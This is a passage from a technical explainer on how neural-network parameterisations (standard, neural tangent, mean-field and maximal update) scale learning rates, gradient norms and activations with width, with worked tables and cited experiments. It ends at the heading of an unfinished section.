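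Suppose that only the readout learns, on one example, with width n = 1,024 and learning rate η = 0.01. Under squared error with a single output, each step multiplies the difference between the output and the target by 1 − ηn = −9.24, so after five steps the difference is about 67,000 times larger in magnitude. Under cross-entropy with several classes, one step can change the logits by at most about 14. That step puts nearly all the probability on the correct class, which leaves almost no error on this example.

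Squared error on the softmax probabilities does not give the same benefit. When the logits are large, the probabilities barely respond to them, so the extra softmax derivative makes the gradients vanish.

Haas and colleagues turned this into a map of learning-rate regimes for SGD. Let η be proportional to n^(−α), so that a larger α means a rate that falls faster with width. For an MLP with at least two hidden layers trained with cross-entropy, the regimes are:

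| Regime | α | Logits | Activations and gradient entries | Change in hidden-layer activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 1 or more | bounded | stable | vanishes, at 1/√n or faster |
| Controlled divergence | from ½ to below 1 | grow as n^(1−α) | stable | n^(½−α) |
| Catastrophic | below ½ | diverge | diverge | diverges |

At α = ½ the logits grow as √n, but the change in every hidden layer above the first does not depend on width. With squared error there is no controlled regime, and training diverges catastrophically for any α below 1. The result holds for a fixed depth, a fixed number of steps and a smooth approximation of ReLU. Haas and colleagues give a scaling argument for the catastrophic regime under cross-entropy, not a full proof.

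The boundary is at α = ½ because of the hidden layers. If α is smaller, updating the first n-by-n matrix changes its pre-activations by n^(½−α), which grows with width. The next layer then receives a larger input, so its pre-activations change by the square of that amount, and the exponent keeps growing from layer to layer. The backward pass makes this worse. Once η is much larger than 1/√n, the size of the readout's starting weights, the readout's updates outweigh those weights. The error signal below the readout then grows with width, which makes the next hidden updates larger still. If α is at least ½, the error signal stays bounded in length, so the gradient norm of a hidden matrix still grows no faster than √n.

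An MLP with a single hidden layer has no n-by-n matrix. Haas and colleagues' theory predicts that under cross-entropy it can tolerate a fixed learning rate at any width.

### Tests of the regimes

Haas and colleagues trained eight-layer MLPs with SGD for one epoch on MNIST and CIFAR-10, at widths up to 16,384, and looked for the highest learning rate that still worked. The exponent of this rate in width was closest to −1 under squared error and closest to −½ under cross-entropy, as predicted. They counted a squared-error run as failed when it produced invalid numbers, and a cross-entropy run as failed when its accuracy fell below 20%. This difference could shift the threshold at a given width, but it is unlikely to change the exponent by ½.

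The best learning rate was often close to the highest stable one. On CIFAR-10 it fell more slowly than the stability limit at first, then met that limit at some width below about 16,000. Under squared error the best rate also scaled as 1/n, but the results were poor because the hidden layers hardly learned and the loss did not improve steadily with width.

The language-model experiments used a six-block Transformer at widths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. With SGD, both the highest stable learning rate and the best learning rate fell as 1/√n, where n is the width, which fits the hidden-layer limit.

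The best learning rate scales differently under Adam because Adam removes the gradient's scale. In MLPs on images, the best rate fell at close to 1/n under both losses. In the Transformer it fell at about 1/√n, but when Haas and colleagues removed the learned gains in the normalisation layers, the exponent moved towards −1. A gain multiplies one entry at a time, so there is no sum over n terms to amplify its update, and it learns best at a rate that does not fall with width. A single rate for all layers is therefore a compromise between gains and matrices. That would also explain why Everett and colleagues found 1/n for the matrices once the embeddings had a separate rate. The Adam result for Transformers comes from one random seed.

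Self-correction also helps in some shallow networks. Haas and colleagues trained three-layer MLPs with a fixed learning rate of 0.03, which in theory should make the hidden activations explode. Within ten steps, many units had switched off, which contained the growth at moderate widths. The hidden activations were still slowly diverging, and they expect training to fail at larger widths. In deeper networks, several hidden layers explode together, and the growth is harder to contain.

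### The price of large logits

Under controlled divergence, activations and gradients stay stable as the network widens, but the logits grow. The network becomes more confident, even when it is wrong, so the cross-entropy loss on misclassified examples also grows. Haas and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why standard networks are often overconfident and why developers of large language models add the z-loss, a penalty on large logits. Their paper does not test either suggestion directly. Large logits can also exceed the range of the low-precision numbers used in training, a problem the theory ignores.

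### What would settle the dispute

The best evidence so far comes from comparing loss functions. Weak alignment should allow a higher learning rate under squared error as well as under cross-entropy, because that explanation doesn't depend on the loss. But in Haas and colleagues' MLPs, the highest stable rate under squared error fell as 1/n, as full alignment predicts. For SGD on MLPs, cross-entropy's tolerance of large logits is therefore the better explanation.

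Nobody has run that comparison on Transformers trained with Adam for 50,000 steps, the setting where Everett and colleagues measured alignment. A decisive experiment would train such models at several widths with both losses, and record ΔW x, W₀Δx and the largest stretching factor of ΔW at the readout throughout training. The logit change from the readout's accumulated update should grow more slowly than ηn as width increases if alignment weakens over a long run, and should otherwise stay proportional to ηn to the end of training.

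## How do the neural tangent and mean-field parameterisations change the norms?

Under the standard parameterisation, the gradient norm of a hidden weight matrix grows as √n, where n is the width. Moving a constant factor out of the weights and into a fixed multiplier can remove that growth, and with a matching change of learning rate, the network trains exactly as before. The gradient norm therefore depends partly on the choice of parameterisation.

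### Moving a factor between weights and multiplier

In Yang and Hu's notation, a layer's matrix is W = m·w, where the multiplier m = n^(−a) is fixed and training updates w. The exponents b and c set the initial size of w and the learning rate, respectively.

Replacing m by θm and w by w/θ, for any positive number θ, leaves the output unchanged, but the gradient with respect to w becomes θ times as large and an SGD step changes W by θ² times as much. Dividing the learning rate by θ² restores the original change in W. The same holds at every later step, so the two networks compute the same function throughout training.

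Adam rescales the gradient, so its steps do not grow with θ. The multiplier still contributes one factor of θ, so dividing the learning rate by θ is enough. Everett and colleagues add a third case, Adafactor, an optimiser that also scales each step by the size of the weights and needs no correction.

At width 4,096, θ = 1/64 changes a hidden matrix as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1 | 1/64 |
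| Initial entry size of w | 1/64 | 1 |
| Gradient norm | 64 | 1 |
| Learning rate for SGD | 0.001 | 4.1 |
| Learning rate for Adam | 0.001 | 0.064 |

Both columns describe the same network, trained in the same way. In exponents, the change adds ½ to a, subtracts ½ from b, and subtracts 1 from c for SGD or ½ for Adam. Interpreting a reported gradient norm, or a learning rate of 4, requires knowing the multiplier. In both columns, one step moves W the same distance and changes the activations and logits by the same amount.

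### The neural tangent parameterisation

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) sets out the neural tangent parameterisation (NTP). Every weight starts as a sample from a standard Gaussian, the forward pass multiplies each weight matrix by 1/√fan-in, and all layers share one learning rate.

The multiplier also appears in the gradient, whose norm becomes

‖δ‖ · ‖x‖/√fan-in,

which is the length of the error signal times the RMS size of the layer's input. Neither depends on width, so the gradient norm is Θ(1) in every layer. In the ReLU network from the earlier examples (with the factor of 2 kept in the variance of w), every weight matrix has a gradient norm of about 1, at width 1,024 and at width 4,096. With ten hidden layers, the total over all eleven matrices is √11, or about 3.3, where the standard parameterisation gave 115 and 210.

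The multiplier also reduces the weights' influence on training in a wide network, so Jacot and colleagues gave the biases their own multiplier of 0.1 and used a learning rate of 1.0. They compared the result to an ordinary network of width 100 with a learning rate of 0.01. The rescaling rule explains the comparison, because at width 100 the effective learning rate is 1.0/100 = 0.01 for W and 0.1² × 1.0 = 0.01 for the biases.

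In NTP, one learning rate stays stable at every width, so Park and colleagues ran most of their experiments in it. Their largest stable rate was constant in NTP and fell as 1/n in the standard parameterisation, as the rescaling rule requires. But in MLPs, convolutional networks and residual networks without batch normalisation (which rescales activations using batch statistics), the ratio of learning rate to batch size that gave the best test accuracy grew in proportion to width in NTP. This is equivalent to a constant best ratio in the standard parameterisation. Since the learning rate cannot exceed the largest stable rate and a batch must contain at least one example, a wide enough network cannot reach its best ratio.

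### Why the hidden activations barely move

A width-independent gradient norm might seem to promise width-independent learning in the hidden layers, but it does not. One SGD step changes w by −(η/√n) δxᵀ, where η is the learning rate, and therefore changes W by −(η/n) δxᵀ. If the same x comes through again, the layer's output changes by

ΔW x = −(η/n) ‖x‖² δ = −η δ,

taking the activations to have an RMS size of 1. The vector of pre-activations moves by η times the error signal, a distance of about η at any width. Its own length is of order √n. Each pre-activation therefore moves by only about η/√n.

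With η = 1, the step moves the vector by about 2.2% of its length at width 1,024 and 1.1% at width 4,096. Yang and Hu find the same 1/√n scaling for a network with one hidden layer, and show that it holds after any fixed number of steps.

The logits still change by an amount of order one. The readout's update moves them by η times the error at the output, and the rest of the change comes from the hidden layers. Each of the n activations changes by about 1/√n and is multiplied by a readout weight of about 1/√n. Because the changes are aligned with the readout weights, the n products add up to about 1.

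In the ten-layer example, the diagonal of the tangent kernel, which sets how strongly a small step changes the output, is 11 at every width. Each of the eleven matrices contributes 1, so ten elevenths of the response comes from matrices below the readout. Jacot and colleagues note more generally that individual activations move less as a layer widens, but their collective movement remains significant.

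### The kernel regime

Because the activations barely move, the output's gradients, and therefore the tangent kernel, barely change either. Jacot and colleagues proved that, under NTP in the infinite-width limit, the kernel converges at initialisation to a fixed function K and stays constant during training. K depends only on the depth, the activation function and the initial variance. Their proof assumes a smooth activation function, though they do not think this is strictly necessary.

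Training on an example x_t with target y_t then changes the output at any input x according to

f_new(x) = f_old(x) − η K(x, x_t) ℒ′(f_old(x_t), y_t),

where ℒ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. K acts as a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. This is the kernel regime. Under squared error, the network's errors on the training set split into independent patterns, the eigenvectors of K, and each shrinks exponentially at a rate set by its eigenvalue. Patterns with large eigenvalues disappear first, which Jacot and colleagues offer as a theoretical reason for stopping training early.

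*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* describes the same regime in terms of the weights. It replaces the network with its first-order approximation around the starting parameters p₀:

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (p − p₀).

This model is linear in the parameters, though not in the input. Below a threshold learning rate, the training path of a wide network stays within order 1/√n of the linear model's. The result also holds for the standard parameterisation with a learning rate smaller by a factor of the width, so the linear regime does not require the multipliers.

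The paper reports how far the weights moved in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained in NTP on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps at a learning rate of 1.0. Relative to their starting norms, the changes in the input and output matrices fell as 1/√n, and the changes in the middle matrices fell as 1/n. This is because every matrix has a gradient of norm Θ(1) and so moves a distance of order one, while the starting norms grow with n. The starting norm of w is of order √n for the input and output matrices, which have a fixed number of rows or columns, and of order n for the n-by-n middle matrices.

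In the kernel regime, the network learns no new representation of its inputs. Yang and Hu track the similarity between the final hidden activations of two inputs, x·x′/n. In NTP, training changes this similarity by an amount of order 1/√n, which vanishes in the infinite-width limit. In that limit, pretraining the network and then fitting a new readout therefore gives the same result as fitting a readout to random hidden layers. In a plot of word embeddings for large US cities and states, the embeddings from the kernel limit look essentially random, while those from networks that learn features separate cities from states more clearly as width grows.

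Yang and Hu also proved that, at infinite width, every choice of a, b and c gives either feature learning or the kernel regime, but not both, provided the choice keeps the activations and logits bounded and lets the output change. Their proof covers tanh and a smooth approximation of ReLU, for a number of training steps that does not grow with width.

### The mean-field scaling

Raising the NTP learning rate of the hidden layers by a factor of √n would change their activations by order one. But those changes line up with the readout weights, so they would shift the logits by order √n. Feature learning with bounded logits therefore needs readout weights of order 1/n instead of 1/√n.

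A readout of this size appeared first in work on networks with one hidden layer. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, wrote the output as a plain average over N hidden units:

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ σ(x; θᵢ),

where θᵢ holds all the weights of unit i. The units are interchangeable, so the loss depends only on how their weights are distributed. As N grows, SGD follows a differential equation for that distribution, much as a gas of many particles follows an equation for its density. N does not appear in the equation, so networks of different large widths train alike. In a test with 800 units and 40-dimensional inputs, the network learned to distinguish two Gaussian clouds that had the same centre but different spreads. The distribution of weight lengths during training closely matched the equation's solution.

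Mei and colleagues update each unit by

θᵢ ← θᵢ + 2s (y − f) ∇σ(x; θᵢ),

where s is the step size. The true gradient of the squared error contains a factor of 1/N, because each unit contributes only 1/N of the output, but the update does not. Their step size s therefore corresponds to a learning rate of N·s on the true gradient. This is the sense in which the mean-field scaling has a learning rate of order n.

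Yang and Hu note that several earlier extensions of the mean-field parameterisation to deep networks did not use the usual hidden weight variance of 1/n, and that a variance of 1/n² leaves the network stuck at its initial function. Everett and colleagues use a version, which they credit to Bordelon and Pehlevan, that keeps the usual variance. It is NTP with the output divided by √n and the learning rate multiplied by n.

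The smaller output weights shrink every error signal below the readout by a factor of √n, to length Θ(1/√n). The hidden gradient norm falls from Θ(1) to Θ(1/√n). The readout's gradient shrinks by the same factor, because its multiplier is now 1/n. The larger learning rate more than compensates, so each step moves the weights √n times as far as in NTP. The table compares one step on a hidden matrix of the ReLU network.

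| | NTP, width 1,024 | NTP, width 4,096 | Mean-field, width 1,024 | Mean-field, width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Learning rate | 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Distance the pre-activations move | 1 | 1 | 32 | 64 |
| As a share of their length | 2.2% | 1.1% | 71% | 71% |

A smaller learning-rate constant would lower the 71% equally at both widths. Of the two parameterisations, only mean-field keeps its hidden layers learning as width grows, although its gradient norm shrinks.

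A mean-field network also starts with an output close to zero. Each logit at initialisation is a sum of n terms with random signs, each of order 1/n, so its size is about 1/√n. In the example, that is about 0.02 at width 4,096, compared with 1.4 in NTP. According to Yang and Hu's theorem, the initial output tends to zero as the width grows in every stable parameterisation that learns features.

### Four parameterisations, two networks

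Everett and colleagues list the multiplier, the initial variance and the gradient entry size for four parameterisations, including the maximal update parameterisation (μP), which is derived in the next section. The multiplier times the initial entry size of w gives the initial size of the weights that the network actually uses.

| | Input: multiplier × size | Hidden: multiplier × size | Readout: multiplier × size |
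|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 1 × 1 | 1 × 1/√n | 1 × 1/√n |
| NTP | 1 × 1 | 1/√n × 1 | 1/√n × 1 |
| μP | √n × 1/√n | 1 × 1/√n | 1/√n × 1/√n |
| Mean-field | 1 × 1 | 1/√n × 1 | 1/n × 1 |

At initialisation, the product of the weight multiplier and the initial standard deviation is the same in all four parameterisations for the input and hidden layers. At the readout, this product is 1/√n in SP and NTP, and 1/n in μP and mean-field. SP and NTP therefore give the same distribution of networks at initialisation, as do μP and mean-field.

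The next table converts the sizes of the gradient entries into norms. Its last two columns use the fully aligned theory. They give the largest stable learning rate for SGD when all layers share one rate, and the change in each hidden pre-activation after one step at that rate.

| | Input gradient norm | Hidden gradient norm | Readout gradient norm | Learning rate | Change in a hidden pre-activation |
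|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 1 | √n | √n | 1/n | 1/√n |
| NTP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/√n |
| μP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-field | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/√n | n | 1 |

NTP and μP have the same learning rate and the same gradient norms in every layer, so gradient norms alone cannot distinguish them. But in NTP the hidden activations stop changing during training as the width grows. The input and hidden multipliers are √n times larger in μP, so the same step in w changes W √n times as much.

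The rescaling rule links the rows in pairs. Applying it to a mean-field network, with every multiplier scaled up by √n and the learning rate divided by n, gives μP. These factors are the same in all layers, so a single learning rate in the mean-field parameterisation corresponds to a single learning rate in μP.

SP and NTP match only if SP uses separate learning rates for its layers. They share an input layer, but their hidden and readout multipliers differ by √n. A constant learning rate in NTP therefore corresponds to a constant rate for the input matrix in SP and a rate of 1/n for all the other matrices. If SP uses a single rate of 1/n, its input matrix trains far less than in NTP.

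μP can be written in more than one form, and these forms train identically but have different gradient norms. *Tensor Programs V* gives a form without multipliers, with SGD learning rates proportional to n, 1 and 1/n for the input, hidden and readout layers. The gradient norms for these layers then scale as 1/√n, 1 and √n.

Everett and colleagues also list the largest stable learning rate for each layer. For SGD with fully aligned updates, the rates for the input, hidden and readout layers are √n, 1/√n and 1/n in SP, and √n, √n and 1 in NTP. The NTP rates for the hidden and readout layers are n times the SP rates, as the rescaling rule predicts. The caption misprints the "full alignment" exponents as ½, the value for no alignment, but the text gives them as 1.

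These equivalences assume exact arithmetic, and Adam can break them. Adam divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of its size plus a small constant, epsilon, usually around 10⁻⁸. Rescaling a layer changes the gradient but not epsilon, so gradient entries can fall below epsilon in parameterisations that make them tiny. This is most likely in mean-field networks, whose hidden gradient entries shrink as n^(−3/2). In Everett and colleagues' Transformers, equivalent parameterisations reached clearly different losses with the default epsilon. Using a much smaller epsilon, scaling epsilon separately for each layer, or removing it from Adam improved NTP modestly and mean-field substantially, and left SP and μP unchanged. After these fixes, SP matched NTP and μP matched mean-field almost exactly.

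### A width sweep from 16 to 4,096

In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Yang and colleagues compared NTP and μP by training ReLU networks of widths 16 to 4,096 on 200 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. The networks had three weight matrices and no biases. Each run was repeated ten times and lasted 10,000 full-batch steps, enough to bring the average training loss below 0.01 at every width. The researchers wrote both parameterisations without multipliers and put the differences into the initial weights and the layers' learning rates, so that the two would coincide at width 1.

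| Quantity, comparing the trained network with its start | NTP | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change in the second layer's pre-activations | falls as 1/√n | roughly constant |
| Relative change in the hidden matrix, spectral norm | falls as 1/√n | roughly constant |
| Alignment of the trained readout with its input | stays at 1/√n | grows to order one |

Over this range of widths, a quantity that falls as 1/√n shrinks 16-fold. The readout result follows from the size of the updates. In NTP, the update to the readout weights W has length of order 1/√n, while the initial weights have length of order one, so the random initial weights dominate. In μP, both have length of order 1/√n, so training can turn the readout towards the activations.

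The theory behind these exponents assumes few training steps relative to the width, but every network in the experiment took more steps than it had hidden units per layer. Yang and colleagues were surprised that the norms still followed power laws so closely. The experiment is strong evidence for the scaling of the activations, but it provides little evidence about which parameterisation is better, because both sets of networks fitted the 200 images and the task was very small.

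The same runs also explain why the weights of a wide network are often said not to move. The relative change in the hidden matrix, measured by the Frobenius norm, falls with width even in μP. A random n-by-n starting matrix has a Frobenius norm of order √n spread over n directions, while the update has a norm of order one concentrated in a few. The ratio is of order 1/√n, even though the update is as large as the starting matrix along the directions that the activations use. In NTP the update is √n times smaller, which gives the 1/n scaling that *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth* measured for the middle layers. A small relative change in Frobenius norm can therefore occur in either regime, and only the exponent of its decay with width distinguishes them.

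## How does the maximal update parameterisation control activations and updates?

The maximal update parameterisation (μP) gives the input, hidden and readout layers different starting scales and learning rates, so that a training step changes every layer's activations by an amount that does not depend on the width n. Yang and Hu designed it to move every weight matrix as far as possible without making the activations or the output blow up. *Tensor Programs V*, by Yang and colleagues, turns this aim into requirements that should hold at any time during training:

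- The entries of every activation and pre-activation vector have order one.
- The output has order one at most, and may start close to zero.
- Every weight matrix changes as much, in powers of n, as stability allows.

The limits on activations and outputs keep their values within the range of low-precision arithmetic. "Maximal" refers to the requirement that each weight matrix move as much as stability allows. A matrix that moves less stays at its random starting values in the infinite-width limit, where its learning rate stops mattering. The learning rate does matter in a narrow network, so a rate tuned there would transfer poorly to a wide one.

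### Adding up n terms

A pre-activation in a hidden layer is a sum of n terms Wᵢⱼxⱼ, where each xⱼ has order one. If the entries of W have a fixed size, the sum grows as √n for random weights and as n for aligned updates. It therefore stays at order one if the initial weights have entries of order 1/√n and the updates have entries of order 1/n.

In the input layer, the sum always has 3,072 terms, so the starting weights and the updates can both have entries of order one.

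The readout's updates need entries of order 1/n, for the same reason as the hidden updates. Its initial weights also need entries of order 1/n, even though they are random, because training aligns the hidden activations with them, as with the mean-field readout. If the initial entries were of order 1/√n, this alignment could shift the logits by order √n.

The activations also align with the hidden layers' initial weights, but this does no harm. A hidden matrix with entries of size 1/√n has a spectral norm of about 2, so it turns a change of length √n into one of length at most about 2√n. That change is spread across n outputs, so each changes by order one. A readout matrix with entries of size 1/√n has a spectral norm of about 1, but it can concentrate a change of length √n on ten logits, changing them by order √n.

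Yang and colleagues illustrate the hidden-layer case with an n × n Gaussian matrix A whose entries have variance 1/n. Multiplying a vector of ones by Aᵀ gives a vector x that depends strongly on A. Each entry of Ax is a sum of n squares, which is close to 1, plus a random part with a standard deviation of about 1. If x were independent of A, only the random part would remain, so the dependence shifts each entry by about 1 at any width, rather than by √n.

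### Learning rates for SGD

An SGD update is the learning rate times the gradient, whose entries are δᵢxⱼ, where δ is the error signal and x is the layer's input. At the logits, δ has order one. The readout weights have size 1/n, so the error signal at the last hidden layer has entries of about 1/n, and the hidden matrices preserve that size as the signal passes back through them. The learning rate for each matrix is then the required update size divided by the gradient size.

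| Matrix | Starting entries | Gradient entries | Update entries needed | SGD learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1/n | 1 | n |
| Hidden | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n | 1 |
| Readout | 1/n | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |

A common base rate η multiplies all three learning rates. Biases follow the input rule, because each bias has a gradient of order 1/n and no sum over the width amplifies its update. Adam needs different rates because it rescales the gradient.

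The two-vector network that blew up under the standard parameterisation shows the effect of these rules. Its output is (V·U)x, and one step now turns V into V + (θ/n)U and U into U + θnV, where θ is again a number of order one. The output becomes

(V·U + (θ/n) U·U + θn V·V + θ² U·V) x.

U·U is about n, and V·V is about 1/n because the n entries of V have size 1/n. The two middle terms are therefore each about θ, while the outer two shrink as 1/√n. At any width, the output moves from nearly zero to about 2θx, and the two layers contribute equally.

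Yang and Hu tested the stability prediction on ReLU networks with two hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with squared error. The largest usable learning rate fell as 1/n under the standard parameterisation and stayed constant under μP.

### What happens to the norms

Activation norms still grow as √n under μP, by design. The error signal does change. It has n entries of about 1/n in each hidden layer, so its length is about 1/√n, where the standard parameterisation keeps it at order one. The hidden gradient norm is the product of the two lengths, and the factors of √n cancel:

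‖δ‖ · ‖x‖ ≈ (1/√n) · √n = 1.

The readout's updates also have entries of about 1/n, so the length of the error signal in the hidden layers stays at order 1/√n over any fixed number of steps. The gradient norm of the input matrix falls as 1/√n because its input vector has a fixed length. The gradient norm of the readout grows as √n because the error signal at the logits is of order one.

In practice, an engineer chooses a base width at which μP and the standard parameterisation coincide, and the two differ at other widths. With a base width of 1,024, the μP network at width 4,096 has an input learning rate four times higher, the same hidden rate, a readout rate four times lower, and readout weights that start at half the standard size. The table applies this to the ReLU network from the earlier examples, with η = 0.001. Its last three rows give the change after one step due to the named layer's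 own update.

| | Both, width 1,024 | Standard, width 4,096 | μP, width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation norm | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| Error signal norm, hidden layers | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Input gradient norm | 55 | 55 | 28 |
| Hidden gradient norm | 32 | 64 | 32 |
| Readout gradient norm | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| Typical size of a starting logit | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Change in a first-layer pre-activation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
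| Change in a hidden pre-activation | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Change in the logits | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The hidden activations have the same norm in both networks at width 4,096. Under μP, one training step changes each activation entry by about the same amount at any width.

This scaling is harder to see in a training log that records only one gradient norm for the whole model. With ten hidden layers, the total norm is 115 at width 1,024. At width 4,096 it is 119 under μP and 210 under the standard parameterisation. But the readout's share under μP keeps growing with width, and the total reaches about 270 at width 65,536, even though each hidden gradient still has a norm of 32.

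### Three forms of the same parameterisation

Yang and colleagues write μP in three forms, which train identically because the rescaling rule converts each into the others. Each table cell gives the values for the input, hidden and readout layers, in that order.

| Form | Fixed multipliers | Starting entries | SGD learning rates | Gradient norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No multipliers | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1/√n, 1/n | n, 1, 1/n | 1/√n, 1, √n |
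| Readout multiplier | 1, 1, 1/n | 1, 1/√n, 1 | n, 1, n | 1/√n, 1, 1/√n |
| One learning rate | √n, 1, 1/√n | 1/√n, 1/√n, 1/√n | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The form with no multipliers needs no change to the network's code, only to its initialisation and optimiser settings. The readout-multiplier form gives the embedding and the readout the same starting scale and learning rate, so a language model can use one matrix for both. The form with one learning rate, which Yang and Hu introduced, also allows this. The translation library fairseq already used that form's embedding rule by default, with small starting entries and a multiplier of √n.

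The hidden gradient norm is 1 in every form of μP, but the readout gradient norm can grow, shrink or stay constant with width without any change in training. The scaling of the readout gradient norm alone therefore doesn't show whether μP is implemented correctly.

For SGD, a more useful quantity is the learning rate times a layer's squared gradient norm, which is roughly how much a small step on that layer lowers the loss. Rescaling the layer does not change it. Under μP it is of order one for every layer in all three forms. Under the standard parameterisation with a fixed learning rate, it grows as n for the hidden and readout layers. It is also of order one under NTP, so it can be used to check whether training is stable but not whether the hidden layers learn features.

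### The spectral condition

The rules so far treat input, hidden and readout layers separately. In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Yang and colleagues replace them with one condition for every layer. The weight matrix W and each update ΔW should both have a spectral norm proportional to

√(fan-out/fan-in).

Under the maximal update parameterisation, with fixed input and output sizes, the spectral norm scales with width n as √n for the input matrix and 1/√n for the readout, and stays of order 1 for a hidden matrix.

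The condition keeps activations from growing too large, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose that the vector x entering a layer has a length of order √fan-in, which means entries of order one. A matrix cannot lengthen a vector by more than its spectral norm, so

‖Wx‖ ≤ √(fan-out/fan-in) · √fan-in = √fan-out,

up to a constant. The output therefore has entries of order one at most. Now suppose that a training step changes the weights by ΔW and the incoming vector by Δx, which also has a length of order √fan-in at most. The output changes by

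ΔW x + W Δx + ΔW Δx.

Each of the three terms has a length of order √fan-out at most, so their sum does too. ReLU cannot increase the length of a vector or of a change in a vector, so the bound also holds for the next layer's input, and the argument repeats for each layer from the input to the output.

### Why the bound is tight

The condition works because matrices in a network stretch the vectors they act on nearly as much as their spectral norms allow. An upper bound alone would allow the activations to shrink or stop changing.

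When a layer's fan-out is at least as large as its fan-in, the spectral norm of its random Gaussian starting weights is at most about twice the factor by which they lengthen a typical vector. An update from a single example lengthens that example's input x by exactly the update's spectral norm, because x is the direction it stretches most.

For larger batches and several steps, Yang and colleagues also assume that the updates do not exactly cancel the starting weights or one another, that the nonlinearity does not wipe out the signal, and that the batch size does not grow with the width. They tested the first two assumptions on small ReLU networks of different widths, and the ratios that should stay constant showed no clear decay with width.

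The readout at initialization is the exception. It is a random matrix with n inputs and only ten outputs, and a matrix of that shape stretches a typical vector far less than its spectral norm allows, about 20 times less at width 4,096. This is why the logits start near zero under μP.

The standard readout has a spectral norm of order one, √n times the condition's limit. The excess is harmless until training aligns the activations with the readout.

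The condition also gives the gradient norms. An SGD update is proportional to the gradient, so a small step changes the loss by about ‖ΔW‖ times the gradient norm. For each layer's update to change the loss by order one, the gradient norm must be of order 1/‖ΔW‖, which is √(fan-in/fan-out). This is 1/√n for the input matrix, 1 for a hidden matrix and √n for the readout, in agreement with the direct calculation. The learning rate is the ratio of ‖ΔW‖ to the gradient norm, so it must scale as fan-out/fan-in.

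The formulas also cover hidden layers of unequal width. For a matrix that takes 4,096 inputs to 1,024 outputs, the learning rate is a quarter of the rate for a square matrix, and the initial weights are about 1/128 in size, compared with 1/64 under the standard rule.

The condition that leads to μP fixes the size of every layer's update. Requiring only that the activations change by order one would not be enough, because if only the first layer learned, the later layers would pass its change on and their activations would change too. Yang and colleagues prove that at large width μP meets the condition on updates throughout training for almost every learning rate, and that no other stable parameterisation defined by the exponents a, b and c does.

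### Why the Frobenius norm misleads

At width 4,096, a hidden matrix and its update under μP have these sizes:

| | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Typical entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | about 2 | 64 | 1/64 |
| Update | about 1 | about 1 | 1/4,096 |

By the last two measures, the update looks 64 times smaller than the weights, but it affects the layer's output about as much as the weights do. The same was true in the width sweep that compared NTP and μP.

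Several optimisers set the size of each update to a fixed fraction of the weights' Frobenius norm. If the fraction is 1%, then at width 1,024, where the weights have a Frobenius norm of 32, the update has a norm of 0.32. An update aligned with the activations then changes the layer's output by 32% of its length. At width 4,096, the change is 64%. Yang and colleagues trace the error to an assumption in earlier work that weights and updates spread their norms over directions in the same way. They correct it by dividing the update by the square root of the smaller of fan-in and fan-out, which makes the change 1% at both widths.

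Some later work states the condition using the operator norm that measures vectors by RMS size. In this norm, weights and updates must be of order one in every layer. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, build an optimiser that enforces this for both updates and weights, rescaling each hidden weight matrix to a fixed spectral norm at every step.

### Applying the rules to a transformer

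The scaling rule for a transformer weight depends on which of its dimensions grow with the model. The residual stream and the feed-forward layers widen, while the vocabulary and the maximum text length stay fixed. The attention and feed-forward matrices, including the first matrix of each feed-forward block, have two growing dimensions and follow the hidden rule. Embeddings, biases and the gains of normalisation layers map a fixed number of inputs to n outputs, so they follow the input rule. The matrix that produces the logits follows the readout rule. A single learned number, such as a softmax temperature, keeps the same starting value and learning rate at every width.

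μP also changes the scaling in attention. A transformer compares a query vector with a key vector by taking their dot product, usually divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each. That is the right factor for unrelated random vectors, whose dot product has a size of about √d. During training, queries and keys become correlated, and their dot product can grow in proportion to d, so μP divides by d instead.

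If a model has four heads at every width, d is 256 at width 1,024 and 1,024 at width 4,096. When queries and keys with entries of order one align completely, dividing by √d gives attention logits of 16 and 32, while dividing by d gives 1 at both widths. But dividing by d also makes the initial logits very small, about 0.06 and 0.03, so each token's attention is almost uniform at first. Yang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by multiplying the logits by a constant that reproduces the usual scaling at the base width.

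Dividing the attention logits by d instead of √d affects scaling only if the heads get wider. Many models, including GPT-3, grow by adding heads of a fixed size, so the choice changes the logits only by a constant factor. Kalra and Barkeshli scaled their models this way, with d = 64 at every width, so dividing by d made the logits 8 times smaller throughout. Yet adding this change to the standard parameterisation, or removing it from μP, made errors in the extrapolated learning rate more harmful as the models widened. Since d never changed, the width exponent cannot explain this. The effect may come from the constant factor, or from noise, because each configuration ran with only one random seed.

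Under μP, the random starting logits shrink with width n as 1/√n, so they are eight times larger at width 64 than at width 4,096. This difference can make a narrow network train differently from a wide one, and make settings tuned on one less suitable for the other. Yang and colleagues recommend starting the readout weights at zero, which removes the difference, and found that this did not harm performance. They recommend the same for the query matrices, because smaller attention heads also start with larger random logits under μP.

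When the readout weights are initialised to zero, no error signal reaches the layers below, so their gradients are zero on the first step. Only the readout learns on that step, and the hidden layers start learning on the next one. Gradient norms for the hidden layers are therefore informative only from the second step.

### The coordinate check

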